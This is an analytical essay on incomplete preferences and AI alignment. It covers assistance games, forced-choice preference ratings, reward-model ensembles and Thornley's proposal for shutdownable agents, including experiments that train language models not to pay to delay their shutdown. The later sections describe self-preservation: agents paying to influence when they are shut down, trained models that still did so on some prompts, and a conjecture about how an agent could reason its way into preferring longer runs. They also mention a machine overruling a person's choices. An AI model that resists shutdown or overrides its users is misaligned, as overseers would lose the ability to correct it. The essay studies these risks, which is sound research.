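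The method assumes that exact indifference is too rare to matter and that people vote for the candidate they prefer if they have one. A voter who carelessly ticked the first name would therefore look like someone with incomplete preferences. The effect of ballot order also varied widely between counties and was negative in some, which makes the Lorain figures less convincing.

In the same election, about a quarter of the people who voted in Lorain County skipped the two Supreme Court races, the only statewide races in which the ballot did not show the candidates' parties. Between 1 and 5 percent skipped each of the other six. Beresteanu and Rigotti think it plausible that those who skipped could not compare the candidates. If so, at least 27 percent of voters had a gap in the first race and 29 percent in the second. Many of these gaps probably came from ignorance, since a party label would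 have told voters something useful. But voters may also care less about judges than about governors, so to confirm this we would need to add labels to the same races.

### What would an experiment on vagueness need?

Beresteanu and Rigotti use "vagueness" to mean the width of the range of utilities a person gives to an option. Like the other experiments described here, their study does not test whether a gap in preferences comes from a concept with borderline cases.

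We could adapt Elson's example of the traveller who likes large countries. Suppose participants choose a holiday for a client who would pay $100 extra to visit a large country but does not otherwise care about size. She can go to France at full price or to Ireland with a $50 discount, and the two trips are otherwise equally good for her. France is better for her by $50 if it counts as large, and Ireland is better by $50 if it does not. Participants know France's area and exactly what a large country is worth to her, so the only open question is whether the word "large" applies to France. Raising the discount to $55 should not help participants who cannot decide.

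The experimenter could then create the other sources by changing what is left open:

| Source | What is left open | What should close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Whether 550,000 square kilometres is large | A definition of "large" |
| Ignorance | France's area | The area |
| Conflict | How much of her money a large country is worth | A settled trade-off |

If a definition closed the gap only in the first case, and France's area closed it only in the second, we would have some evidence that vagueness and ignorance work differently. But participants might treat the definition of "large" as information about what the client meant, in which case the first case would also involve ignorance. Using participants' own preferences would avoid this problem, but the experimenter could no longer be sure that they knew exactly how much they valued a large country.

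Paying people according to a vague word creates a similar problem. To settle a bet on whether tomorrow's word of the day is "common", someone has to decide whether it is. Participants can then bet on what the judge will decide, which is an ordinary uncertain fact. Even if the experiment worked perfectly, an epistemicist could accept every result and still maintain that "large" has an exact boundary that nobody knows.

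## What goes wrong when a system that learns human preferences mistakes the source?

A program that learns people's preferences from their choices has the same difficulty as the experimenters, and it must also act on its conclusions. Suppose it helps the patient choose between treatment A (20 years at 70 percent quality of life) and treatment B (15 years at 90 percent). She accepts any weight on length of life from 0.35 to 0.55, so she prefers neither treatment. The program cannot observe this directly, and its response when she hesitates depends on what its designers assumed about hesitation.

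### One utility function, known only to the person

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a single utility function, but only the person knows it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell's three principles behind such games: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and it learns them from human behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used such a game to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. In their game, the machine can carry out a proposal, leave things as they are, or defer to the person, who either allows the proposal or switches the machine off.

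In this model, the person has complete preferences and knows what they are, and the machine has to learn them. A patient who does not know her own weight is a different case, because she could not tell the machine what it is even if asked.

Suppose the machine assigns a probability of one half to each of two weights, 0.35 and 0.55. As calculated earlier, choosing A without learning the weight scores 0.835 on average, and choosing after learning it scores 0.85625. The difference of 0.02125 is worth about eleven months of life. If the patient knows her weight, the machine should defer to her because doing so raises the average score by that amount, and it should give up no more than that amount to get her answer.

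Now suppose her values conflict, so she has no single weight to report. The machine can order tests and interviews that would delay treatment and shorten her life by six months under either option. Six months are worth 0.01125 on average, so the machine orders the tests and interviews. At the end she names a weight because the program requires one, and she receives the matching treatment. Whichever treatment that is, she could have lived six months longer by choosing it at the start.

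A machine could avoid this by assigning a probability to her having a definite weight at all. If that probability is one half, and she is free to answer that she has none, the most it should give up for the tests is about 0.0106, slightly less than six months of life, so it would skip them. The standard assistance game does not allow this calculation because it assumes that the utility function exists.

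### When indecision looks like error

Benavoli and colleagues rebuild the assistance game so that the machine really does learn from data. The person sends it a set of her past choices, and it works out how likely each possible utility function is and then decides whether to act. They prove that its best decision depends on two things:

| | The machine is certain of her utilities | The machine is uncertain |
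|---|---|---|
| She never chooses by mistake | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| She sometimes chooses by mistake | Deferring is never best | Depends on her mistakes and its uncertainty |

The patient's figures show why mistakes matter. Let e be the share of occasions on which she picks the treatment that is worse for her. A mistake costs her 0.0425 if her weight is 0.35 and 0.0475 if it is 0.55, so deferring is worth

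0.85625 − 0.045e.

Choosing A for her is worth 0.835, so the machine should defer only if e is below about 0.47. If it models her choices as random, it should overrule her.

The next step is to show that a person who makes no mistakes can look as if she does. Benavoli and colleagues imagine someone with two utility functions who has to choose between options that she cannot compare. She combines the functions using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. They prove that if it does not vary much, her choices look like those of a person who has one utility function, a weighted average of the two, and makes random errors. For options x and y, the size of the apparent error is

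τ × |(ν₁(x) − ν₁(y)) − (ν₂(x) − ν₂(y))|,

where ν₁ and ν₂ are her utility functions and τ measures how much her weight varies. The error is large when the two functions pull in opposite directions and small when they agree.

Suppose the weight the patient happens to use varies around 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A beats B whenever the weight is above 0.444, so she chooses A about 61 percent of the time. A machine that assigns probability 1 to the average function scores A at 0.835 and B at 0.8325, and treats her choices of B as mistakes. It scores deferring to her at about 0.834, which is less than A's score, so it gives her A without asking. The expected gain is equivalent to about two weeks of life, but it isn't real, because B is no worse than A by her own standards.

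Forced choices also prevent the small-improvement test from working. If A offers one more year, it beats B at any weight above 0.40, and she will choose it more than 99 percent of the time. A system that observed this rise from 61 percent would infer that she had been almost indifferent and that the extra year was enough to make her prefer A. She would still have said that she preferred neither if the system had allowed that answer.

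The machine in the example is completely certain, so the proof does not show that forced choice always stops a machine from deferring to people. A machine that gave equal probability to weights of 0.35 and 0.55 would still defer to someone whose apparent error rate was 39 percent. Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from 1,000 simulations, each with a machine that learnt from 30 noisy choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. Machines that tracked their own uncertainty, by any of three methods, sometimes did.

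Benavoli and colleagues' remedy for forced choice is to let the person answer that two options are incomparable. If she makes no mistakes, acting is then never better than deferring on all of her utility functions at once. This guarantee is weak because it doesn't rule out acting when the options are incomparable. Suppose she can't compare A and B, she will get B if nobody intervenes, and the machine proposes A. They assume that she refuses a proposal unless it is better (Bewley's inertia assumption), so deferring leaves her with B. But giving her A is not worse on all of her functions either. They say that the machine would take no action, but that is an extra rule and does not follow from requiring an option to be better on all of her functions. The remedy also fails if she makes ordinary mistakes as well and the machine is certain of her utilities, because deferring is then always worse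 than acting.

### Ratings that train language models

Developers commonly align a language model with human preferences by showing people two of its answers and asking which is better. They use these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then adjust the language model to score well on it. Benavoli and colleagues point out that raters usually have to pick one of the answers, and conclude that the procedure is "flawed from the start". Their theorem is a reason to worry, but they did not test it on a language model, so their work does not show how much harm forcing a choice does.

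Suppose one answer to a medical question is blunt and complete, another is gentler but leaves something out, and 61 percent of raters choose the first. This could have at least three explanations, which call for different responses. The developer could test them by asking the same raters again and by adding pairs in which one answer is slightly better in every respect:

| Explanation for the 61 percent | Same rater, same pair, a week later | Pair in which one answer is slightly better in every respect |
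|---|---|---|
| Raters have firm but opposite preferences | Gives the same rating | Nearly always picks the better answer |
| Each rater is torn | Often changes | Nearly always picks the better answer |
| Each rater judges carelessly | Often changes | Often picks the worse answer |

The last column depends on how the apparent errors arise. If the patient's 61 percent came from a general inability to notice small differences, she would choose A with one extra month over A only about 58 percent of the time. If it comes from conflict, she will take the extra month every time, because it scores higher on both of her utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues draw the same distinction between "proper" incomparability and a limit on how finely someone can discriminate. But the test does not separate conflict from ignorance, because a patient who has a definite weight but does not know it, and guesses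 afresh each time, will show the same pattern.

Adding a "neither" button would help only if the training procedure handles it correctly. If the procedure treats "neither" as a tie, the reward model learns indifference and predicts that a trivial improvement to one option would settle the choice. The method that Benavoli and colleagues use treats "neither" as evidence that the person's utility functions disagree. In their illustration, a simulated person has two utility functions. She chooses option 6.8 over option 2.8 because it scores higher on both (9.47 against 7.25, and 3.05 against 1.79). She keeps both 5.2 and 6.8 because 5.2 scores slightly lower on the first function (9.1) but much higher on the second (8.88). From 100 choices among 60 options, the program recovered two functions close enough to hers to produce the same choices.

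In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang doubts that an extra option would work with real raters. Wang thinks raters would need philosophical training to distinguish incommensurability from both indifference and uncertainty, and that a small group of trained raters would not represent the public. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment only partly supports this. Their untrained participants could distinguish incommensurability from indifference, but disagreed about how to report ignorance when the experimenters hid some of the payments. Answers from a "neither" button would therefore mix ignorance with conflict.

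### Why a list of trade-offs does not identify a hard choice

Wang's broader argument concerns machines that pursue several objectives at once. Designers usually handle this in one of two ways. The planning software in a self-driving car typically adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and picks the route with the best total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well, and nobody claims the weights are morally correct. But any weighted sum gives a complete ranking, so the software can never leave two routes unranked.

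The alternative is to calculate the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved in one respect without becoming worse in another. Wang's example is a study of liver transplants by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of allocation policies. They identified those with the best trade-offs between deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, and left policymakers to choose among them.

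The Pareto front does not identify hard choices either, as the patient's five treatments show. A+ (21 years at 70 percent) is better than A in one respect and worse in none, and C (18 years at 85 percent) is better than D (17 years at 79 percent) in both, so the front consists of A+, B and C. The patient has a gap between C and A+, but she clearly prefers C to B. Another patient, with a definite weight of 0.45, has no gaps, and a third might be indifferent between two options on the front. The front is the same for all three patients because it depends only on the treatments. Wang gives a more extreme example, in which preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on a Pareto front.

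Another possible signal is entropy, which measures how evenly a machine spreads its probabilities over the options. Wang objects that an even spread can also come from uncertainty or equality between the options.

Language models complicate the argument because they readily describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that such a model is predicting what a person would say and has no stake in the options. Wang adds that studies of how language models choose either assume complete preferences or test only whether the models' principles conflict. That criticism is fair, but Wang also concludes that behaviour alone could never reveal incommensurability, which seems too strong if the aim is only to detect gaps in preferences. A researcher could run the small-improvement test on a language model that is allowed to answer "neither", although the test would not reveal the source of a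 gap.

According to Wang, machines that cannot identify hard choices cause three problems for alignment:

- Blockage: every expert might agree on which values matter and also agree that no exact set of weights is correct. A machine with one set of weights could not represent what they agree on.
- Untrustworthiness: we would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy, and we may feel the same about a machine that decides for us.
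- Unreliability: someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking about the choice. A machine that sees only the choice cannot tell which.

The unreliability problem has the most support, since it follows from the same ambiguity that Benavoli and colleagues study formally. The blockage problem arises only if experts could be certain that no weights are correct, which an epistemicist would deny. The argument about trust is the weakest because it concerns how people feel, and Wang concedes that we have long let ordinary software make decisions for us without requiring that it find any of them hard.

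### Does an ensemble detect conflict or a lack of data?

As a possible remedy, Wang suggests giving a machine several reward models that weigh its objectives slightly differently. The machine would prefer an option only if all the models ranked it first, and would treat disagreement as a sign of a hard choice. This is the unanimity rule again, and an ensemble with weights of 0.35 and 0.55 has exactly the patient's preferences, including the gaps. The proposal is conceptual, and Wang has not tested it.

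Engineers already use sets of weights in robust optimisation to protect against errors in an estimate. According to Wang, robust optimisation uses a continuous range of weights and assumes that one of them is correct, whereas the ensemble has separate, exact weights and no correct one. As we saw, the difference between a range and separate weights does not matter under unanimity. The decision rule does matter, because robust optimisation picks the option with the best worst case, which is B (0.8175 against 0.805 for A), and so never reports a gap.

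Whether disagreement in the ensemble is a sign of conflict depends on where its members come from. Suppose a developer trains ten reward models on the choices of a patient whose weight is exactly 0.45. With little data, the models will disagree about A and B, and the machine will report a hard choice even though she prefers A. More data would correct the mistake.

Now suppose the developer trains the ten models on the forced choices of the patient who is torn. With little data, the models disagree again, and this time the report is correct, but only by luck. As the data accumulate, all ten models settle on a weight close to 0.45, because she chooses A 61 percent of the time. They then all rank A higher, and the ensemble reports no difficulty. Disagreement among the models measures how much they have left to learn, so the ensemble is most likely to miss conflict when the models have learnt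 the most.

Wang's proposal works only if the members represent weightings that the person herself accepts. Designers could choose the weights by hand only if they already knew the range of weightings she accepts. The two-function method of Benavoli and colleagues is more promising because it separates the two kinds of disagreement. The program learns two curves, each with a band of uncertainty around it, and more data should narrow the bands without bringing the curves closer together. Benavoli and colleagues also reply to critics who want machines to use sets of probabilities, arguing that a machine can use exact probabilities to learn about a person whose preferences are incomplete.

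The demonstration assumed that the person had two utility functions and answered exactly as the model predicts. Even a perfect version would only distinguish the machine's uncertainty about her preferences from her own indecision. A patient who says "neither" because she doesn't know how much weight she gives each utility function would produce the same two curves as one whose values conflict.

### Vagueness that data cannot remove

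Some gaps come from the words in which people state a machine's goals. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safe" is vague, and that different approaches to AI safety rely on different views of vagueness without examining them:

| View of vagueness | What it implies about values | Preferred kind of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism: there is a sharp boundary that we do not know | There is a correct ranking to find | Learning preferences from behaviour |
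| Incomparabilism: no description of the world could supply a boundary | Values are plural, and no scheme covers them all | Refusing to build or use a system |
| Semantic indeterminism: communities set the boundary by how they use words | Values are fuzzy | Checking that outcomes are equitable |

If the 2021 paper is right, Russell's principles treat every vague goal as a fact to discover. But those principles are a slightly loose match for epistemicism. Epistemicists usually hold that no evidence could reveal the boundary of a vague term, in which case a preference-learning machine could not find it. The machine's designers are instead assuming ordinary ignorance, which evidence can remove. The paper's classification has also changed. It illustrates epistemicism with Mark Zuckerberg's bet that a mathematical law governs whom and what we care about, but an earlier version, Dobbe, Gilbert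 and Mintz (2019), used the same quotation to illustrate semantic indeterminacy.

The earlier version describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. The service wrongly matched some members, 40 percent of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for this task. Better measurements of the error rate would not settle whether the service was "safe", because the two sides disagreed about what it had to be safe for. A precise definition of "safe" might not have settled this either. Amazon was defending a product that worked as its customers expected, and the ACLU was defending people whom the police might misidentify, so the dispute looks at least as much like a conflict of interests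 as a borderline case.

Dobbe and colleagues recommend that developers give the people a system affects ways to object throughout its design, training and use. The earlier version of their paper adds that not building the system should remain an option. Letting people object suits both vagueness and conflict, since someone has to decide in either case, but it would be a slow way to deal with ignorance.

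### Should machines recognise parity?

Ruth Chang argued in the New Statesman (2021) that AI design rests on a mistake about value, because it treats values like lengths or weights and assumes that either one option is better or the two are equally good. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her criticism of two ways of handling trade-offs in hiring. Designers may look for a stand-in for what they value, such as similarity to successful employees, or adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. Neither method allows for candidates who are on a par.

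In the interview *Ruth Chang* (Cherwell, 2026), Chang says that machines should recognise hard choices and present them to people, who can then commit to an option. She compares a machine that decides for us with well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. The career may be no worse than the one the child would have chosen, but the child loses the chance to shape her own life. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's project to redesign how AI systems make such decisions. The project has a grant from UKRI, a British public research funder.

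Goodman (2021) develops the technical side of this case in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. If Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, the usual model infers that she finds the pie at least as good, and predicts that she will choose pie with cream over sorbet. If the two desserts are on a par, the inference is false and the prediction is unreliable. Goodman concludes that Russell's approach fails because what people value depends partly on reasons they create by committing themselves, and their behaviour before they commit does not reveal those reasons.

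That conclusion is partly right, because past behaviour cannot reveal a preference that the patient has not yet formed. But Goodman also argues that machine learning cannot capture human values because it requires a single number to maximise, and the two-function learner of Benavoli and colleagues is a counterexample. A set of functions can leave pie and sorbet unranked, though it cannot show whether they are on a par or incomparable.

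Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring software. Researchers have proposed more than twenty statistical definitions of fairness, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three natural conditions are in general incompatible. Goodman infers that the definitions are on a par, so that people must commit to one of them. This does not follow from the proof, because one condition could still matter more than the others even if a firm cannot satisfy them all, just as C is better than B for the patient although each has its own advantage.

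Wang objects that Chang and Goodman do not discuss language models (Goodman wrote before ChatGPT) and do not explain why a machine needs to recognise hard choices when earlier software did not. Wang also objects that they define hard choices in terms of reasons, although no known machine responds to reasons. This last objection seems avoidable, because the patient responds to reasons even if the program does not, and the program needs to represent the gap in her preferences.

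Wang's practical objection to handing hard choices back to people is stronger. A car that returned control to its driver whenever two routes were incommensurable would be useless and dangerous. The machine could instead pick at random or settle the choice by revising its own objectives. Wang argues that no known technology lets a machine revise its objectives as people do, and that building such a machine might be unwise because it may revise them in ways we do not want. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) similarly argue that Chang's idea of breaking ties by commitment does not apply to robots.

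### Which mistake leads to which design error?

The arguments in this debate have very different kinds of support:

| What is really happening | What the designer assumes | Likely design error | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The machine has not yet learnt her weight | It pays for an answer she does not have | Follows from the arithmetic |
| Conflict | She makes random mistakes | It overrules her, using an average weight | Proved for an idealised machine |
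| Conflict | She is indifferent | It lets a trivial advantage decide | Follows from what indifference means |
| Conflict | A word is vague | It adopts a definition and closes the question | Argued |
| She does not know her weight | Her values conflict | It stops looking for information that would help her | Follows from the arithmetic |
| The machine has too few data | Her values conflict | It hands back a choice that more data would settle | Argued from an example |
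| A word is vague | Someone has yet to discover a fact | It gathers data when people need to agree on a meaning | Argued |
| A word is vague | Her values conflict | It asks her to rethink her values when a definition would do | Argued |

A designer who is unsure of the source has no safe default. A machine that mistakes conflict for ignorance can waste up to eleven months of the patient's life on questions. If it mistakes ignorance for conflict and simply gives her A, she can lose the same eleven months because it never asks the question that would have shown her which treatment to take. The easiest precaution is probably to let her answer "neither" and then ask whether anything she could learn would help her decide, though she may not know.

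## What follows for an agent built with incomplete preferences of its own?

Designers could also give an artificial agent incomplete preferences of its own. The agent might fill the gaps in its preferences if it could do better by doing so, so anyone who relies on those gaps needs to know whether they would last.

### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that gaps in an agent's preferences would not last. The essay withdraws the view Wentworth had defended four years earlier in *Why Subagents?*, that a system with such gaps is like a committee of subagents. Each member has one utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if no member vetoes it. This is the unanimity rule combined with Bewley's inertia assumption. Wentworth's main example was a financial market of traders who each maximise their own utility. Nobody can exploit such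 a committee by leading it through a cycle of trades, although no single utility function describes its behaviour.

In the later essay, John and David have to share a pizza:

| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both committee members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. The committee's preferences therefore show the pattern that the small-improvement test detects, which Wentworth and Lorell call strong incompleteness.

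Suppose that on half of all evenings the two have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second. They could agree to give up both vetoes:

| | First half of evenings | Second half | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vetoes | Mushroom | Anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
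| Give them up | Anchovy | Pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |

They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom. Both of them gain, and the committee now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

The bargain is harder if John and David start with anchovy on three-quarters of evenings. Giving up both vetoes would then lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, so he would refuse. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide part of the contract. If John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability one third, David's average rises to 2.75 and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5. They argue that strongly incomplete preferences always allow an improvement of this kind, so a system that can make binding commitments will tend towards maximising a single utility function.

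They also point out weaknesses in the argument. If John and David expect different offers, there may be no contract that both find attractive. The committee is also oddly short-sighted, because it looks ahead when it signs the contract but then judges each swap on its own. If it always looked ahead, and knew it could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, both members would agree to the first swap for the sake of the second. Some of the gain therefore comes from planning and does not require complete preferences.

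### When there is nobody to bargain

Now suppose both utility functions belong to one person who eats alone. The averages are the same, but she has nobody to sign a contract with, so she can only adopt a policy of accepting both swaps. Both functions favour the policy, even though she has a preferential gap between the two pizzas every evening. This is the puzzle of the two envelopes again, with pepperoni as the improved version of mushroom, and the answer again depends on the source of the gap.

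If the functions are candidates for her true utility function, she should adopt the policy, because it is better whichever is true. But she should not make it binding, because if she later learns that David's function is hers, she will want to refuse the pepperoni.

If the functions are sharpenings of "better", the policy is definitely better than refusing both swaps. But following it would not settle whether anchovy is better than mushroom, and she could accept both swaps for years and still have a preferential gap between the two toppings.

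The case for the policy is weakest if her values conflict. Bales and colleagues would let her refuse it, because it never gives her a pizza she prefers to the one she would otherwise have had. John and David each have complete preferences, so both gain from the policy. The bargaining argument is therefore strongest when there really are parties to the bargain, and an agent's incomplete preferences do not show that it contains such parties.

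### A gap about when the agent stops

Wentworth and Lorell returned to the subject because they thought their argument threatened a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The proposal addresses the problem of designing an agent that does useful work but does not try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Thornley set it out in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) and developed it in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025).

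Complete preferences make this difficult. An agent might be indifferent between a short run and a long one, but any improvement to the long run would make it prefer that run and give it a reason to avoid an early shutdown. Thornley proposes replacing the indifference with a gap. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition that Thornley abbreviates to POST. If it cares about making paperclips, it prefers three paperclips to two when both trajectories are equally long, but it has no preference when the lengths differ. This gap has no limit because it remains however many paperclips either trajectory produces, whereas the patient's gap between the two treatments was about four years wide.

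Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

Real agents rarely choose between definite lengths, because almost any action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley therefore adds a second condition: an agent that lacks a preference between some outcomes prefers not to pay to make one of them more likely. Someone with no preference among five flavours of ice cream, for example, would not bribe the seller to bias the wheel that picks one. From these conditions, Thornley proves that the agent is neutral, meaning that it never pays to shift probability between different lengths. Suppose it has these options:

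| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two | Chance of two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the shutdown time alone | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Pay a paperclip to make a later shutdown more likely | 0 | 2 | 90% |

Giving up a paperclip to influence the shutdown time raises the expected total from 1.2 paperclips to 1.8. But a neutral agent leaves the shutdown time alone, because doing so yields one more paperclip at each length.

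With a few more assumptions, the agent adds up its expected utility at each length and chooses the option with the highest sum, regardless of how likely each length is. It can still invest. Earning nothing in the first step and $3 in the second gives 0 at the shorter length and 3 at the longer, for a sum of 3. Earning $1 at once and nothing later gives 1 at each length, for a sum of 2. This rule ranks any two options that leave the same lengths possible. Thornley expects a competent agent to face only such options once it is deployed, so its preferences will in practice be complete. The gaps matter during training, when the agent learns from them to ignore how likely each length is.

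The agent can be reckless as a result. In one of Thornley's examples, it steals $2 instead of earning $1. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1 to 99 percent, so it almost certainly costs the agent's user a further $100. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal.

### A gap that none of the three sources explains

The agent has this gap because its designers trained it to choose at random, not because of ignorance, conflict or vagueness. It may know exactly how many paperclips each run would produce. It has only one value, so its values can't conflict, and a number of timesteps is not vague.

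The second condition also does not fit the patient. Suppose a coin flip will decide her treatment, and she can raise the chance of treatment A from 50 to 60 percent by giving up a month of life. If she puts a weight of 0.55 on length of life, the extra chance of A is worth about two months, so she should give up the month. If the weight is 0.35, B is better, so she should keep it. By the unanimity rule, she has a gap between giving up the month and keeping it, but Thornley's condition requires her to prefer keeping it. The condition is natural for someone who is indifferent between the treatments, but an ordinary gap does not imply it. Designers can still train an agent to satisfy the condition, which may be enough for Thornley's purpose.

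A neutral agent also violates independence, so no set of utility functions can represent its preferences under the unanimity rule. Thornley gives an example with two lotteries:

- X gives an 80 percent chance of a short run worth 1 and a 20 percent chance of a long run worth 6.
- Y gives a 20 percent chance of a short run worth 1 and an 80 percent chance of a long run worth 5.

The agent prefers X to Y, since X is as good as Y if the run is short and better if it is long. Suppose a coin flip will decide whether the agent gets the lottery it has chosen or a long run worth only 1. Its long runs are then worth about 1.8 on average if it has chosen X and about 2.8 if it has chosen Y, so before the flip it prefers to choose Y.

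So the agent could have a reason to bind itself to Y, or to change its preferences, before the coin lands. This threatens its stability even without bargaining between subagents. Thornley accepts this concern, but expects such changes to be difficult, use up resources and be easy for people to notice. Thornley relies on the agent keeping to a plan, as described earlier, to avoid money pumps. Some philosophers think this is irrational, but Thornley only needs the agent to behave this way, whether or not it is rational.

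### If the agent tried to close the gap

A person with a gap in their preferences often has good reason to try to resolve it. If an agent of Thornley's kind tried to resolve its own gap, it could lose the property that made the gap useful. The rest of this section is conjecture, since an agent trained to choose at random may never examine why it does so.

Suppose the agent came to regard the gap in its preferences as ignorance about whether a long run with three paperclips is better than a short run with one. It might give some probability to the view that only the total number of paperclips matters, and the rest to the view that the two runs cannot be compared. If it ignored the second view because neither run is better on that view, even a small probability for the first would make it prefer the long run. Investigating the question would also take time, so the agent would have a reason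 to keep running until it had an answer.

An agent that saw its incomplete preferences as a conflict to settle might look for a bargain. Its preferences over a short run worth 1, a short run worth 2 and a long run have the same pattern as those over mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell's contract would replace some of the worse short runs with better ones and leave long runs as frequent as before, so the contract itself would not make the agent run longer on average. But the agent could end up preferring the long run to the worse short run, which would give it a reason to influence its shutdown in a later choice between those two.

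The agent could also decide that "better" needed a definition, and choosing "more paperclips in total" would remove the gap in its preferences. Redefining "shutdown" could have a similar effect. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal. Being hit by a car would then not change the length of a robot's trajectory, so the robot could still take care to avoid passing cars. If the agent decided that a temporary pause did not count as shutdown, it could treat two runs with pauses at different times as equally long and prefer one of them.

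The designer therefore has to give the agent a gap in its preferences and also make sure the agent doesn't try to fill it. The designer could test this by letting a trained model reason at length about the options, or giving it more information about them, and checking whether it still chooses at random.

### Training agents to be neutral

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) first tried the training method on simple agents in small grid worlds. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural-network agents and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the newer experiments, an agent plays 32 rounds in environments that look the same to it, and earns less each time it repeats a length. Because it cannot remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose between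 the lengths at random.

The language models faced written choices. In one, a model had to write a policy memo, which could score 7 or 6 if the model kept the default shutdown time and 10 or 8 if it asked for a later one. A model with the intended preferences should choose the 7 half the time and the 10 the other half. After training, both models did almost exactly this on new tasks.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also describes a harder test, with 500 prompts of a kind the models had not seen in training. In one, a model drafting a mayor's speech has a 60 percent chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40 percent chance of a later one, with a score of 9. It can cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30 percent by giving up one point in either case. This trade raises its expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, but a neutral model should refuse it.

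| | Chance of choosing a longer run | Average chance of paying to influence shutdown | Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 99.5% | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 48.7% | 30% | 1% |
| Llama before training | 78.9% | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after training | 50.2% | 23% | 0% |

The first column shows the simpler test and the other two show the harder one. Training on choices between definite lengths clearly affected choices between chances, as Thornley's theory predicts. But a neutral agent should never pay, and these models still had a 23 to 30 percent probability of paying. By Thornley's definition, a model that chooses at random whether to pay has no preference about paying, so these models do not yet prefer to refuse.

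Llama may also have learnt an aversion to changing its shutdown time rather than a gap in its preferences, because it became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so left its score unchanged or raised it at every length. Qwen came closer to the intended pattern, in that it was nearly indifferent when influence left its score unchanged and favoured influence when that raised its score at every length.

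The grid-world agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. On new grids, they collected more of the coins available before their chosen shutdown time than ordinarily trained agents did, 11 percent more with one training algorithm and 18 percent more with another. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that choosing between shutdown times at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

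### What neutrality costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a large loss. Suppose a short run yields 2 coins and a long run yields 100. An agent that always takes the long run collects 100, while a neutral agent that chooses each half the time averages 51. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because the measure compares each run only with other runs of the same length. The loss has no upper limit, since the long run could yield any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness.

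Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who reasons that she should not pay her taxes because she will be better off having kept the money whether or not she goes to jail. She forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had anticipated the comparison with a similar example, in which a car's owner can pay someone to protect her parked car. Such reasoning misleads the owner because she would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep her money and have a smashed one, whereas the neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run.

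That is a good defence of the agent's consistency, but it does not help a user who would have preferred the longer run. In the mayor's speech example, neutrality leaves the user half a point worse off on average.

Whether the drawback is worth accepting depends partly on what agents would do without such training. Thorstad thinks the main arguments that they would resist shutdown when their actions would be catastrophic need much more support. One reason is that preferences can depend on a request. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to continue but prefer to stop when someone asks, because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm or because the agent cares what people want. This is less reassuring for an agent that does not care what people want, and Thornley's proposal is a fallback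 for that case.

### Giving the instruction absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues make the utility function depend on what a person requests, so that shutting down is better if she says "shut down" and staying on is better if she says "stay on". They add that the idea is simple, but that this dependence is hard to learn from preference data.

Even then, an ordinary utility function lets the task outweigh the instruction. If obeying is worth 100 points, the agent will disobey for a task worth 101, and a bigger reward for obedience only raises that threshold. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use lexicographic utilities. The agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only if they tie, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying.

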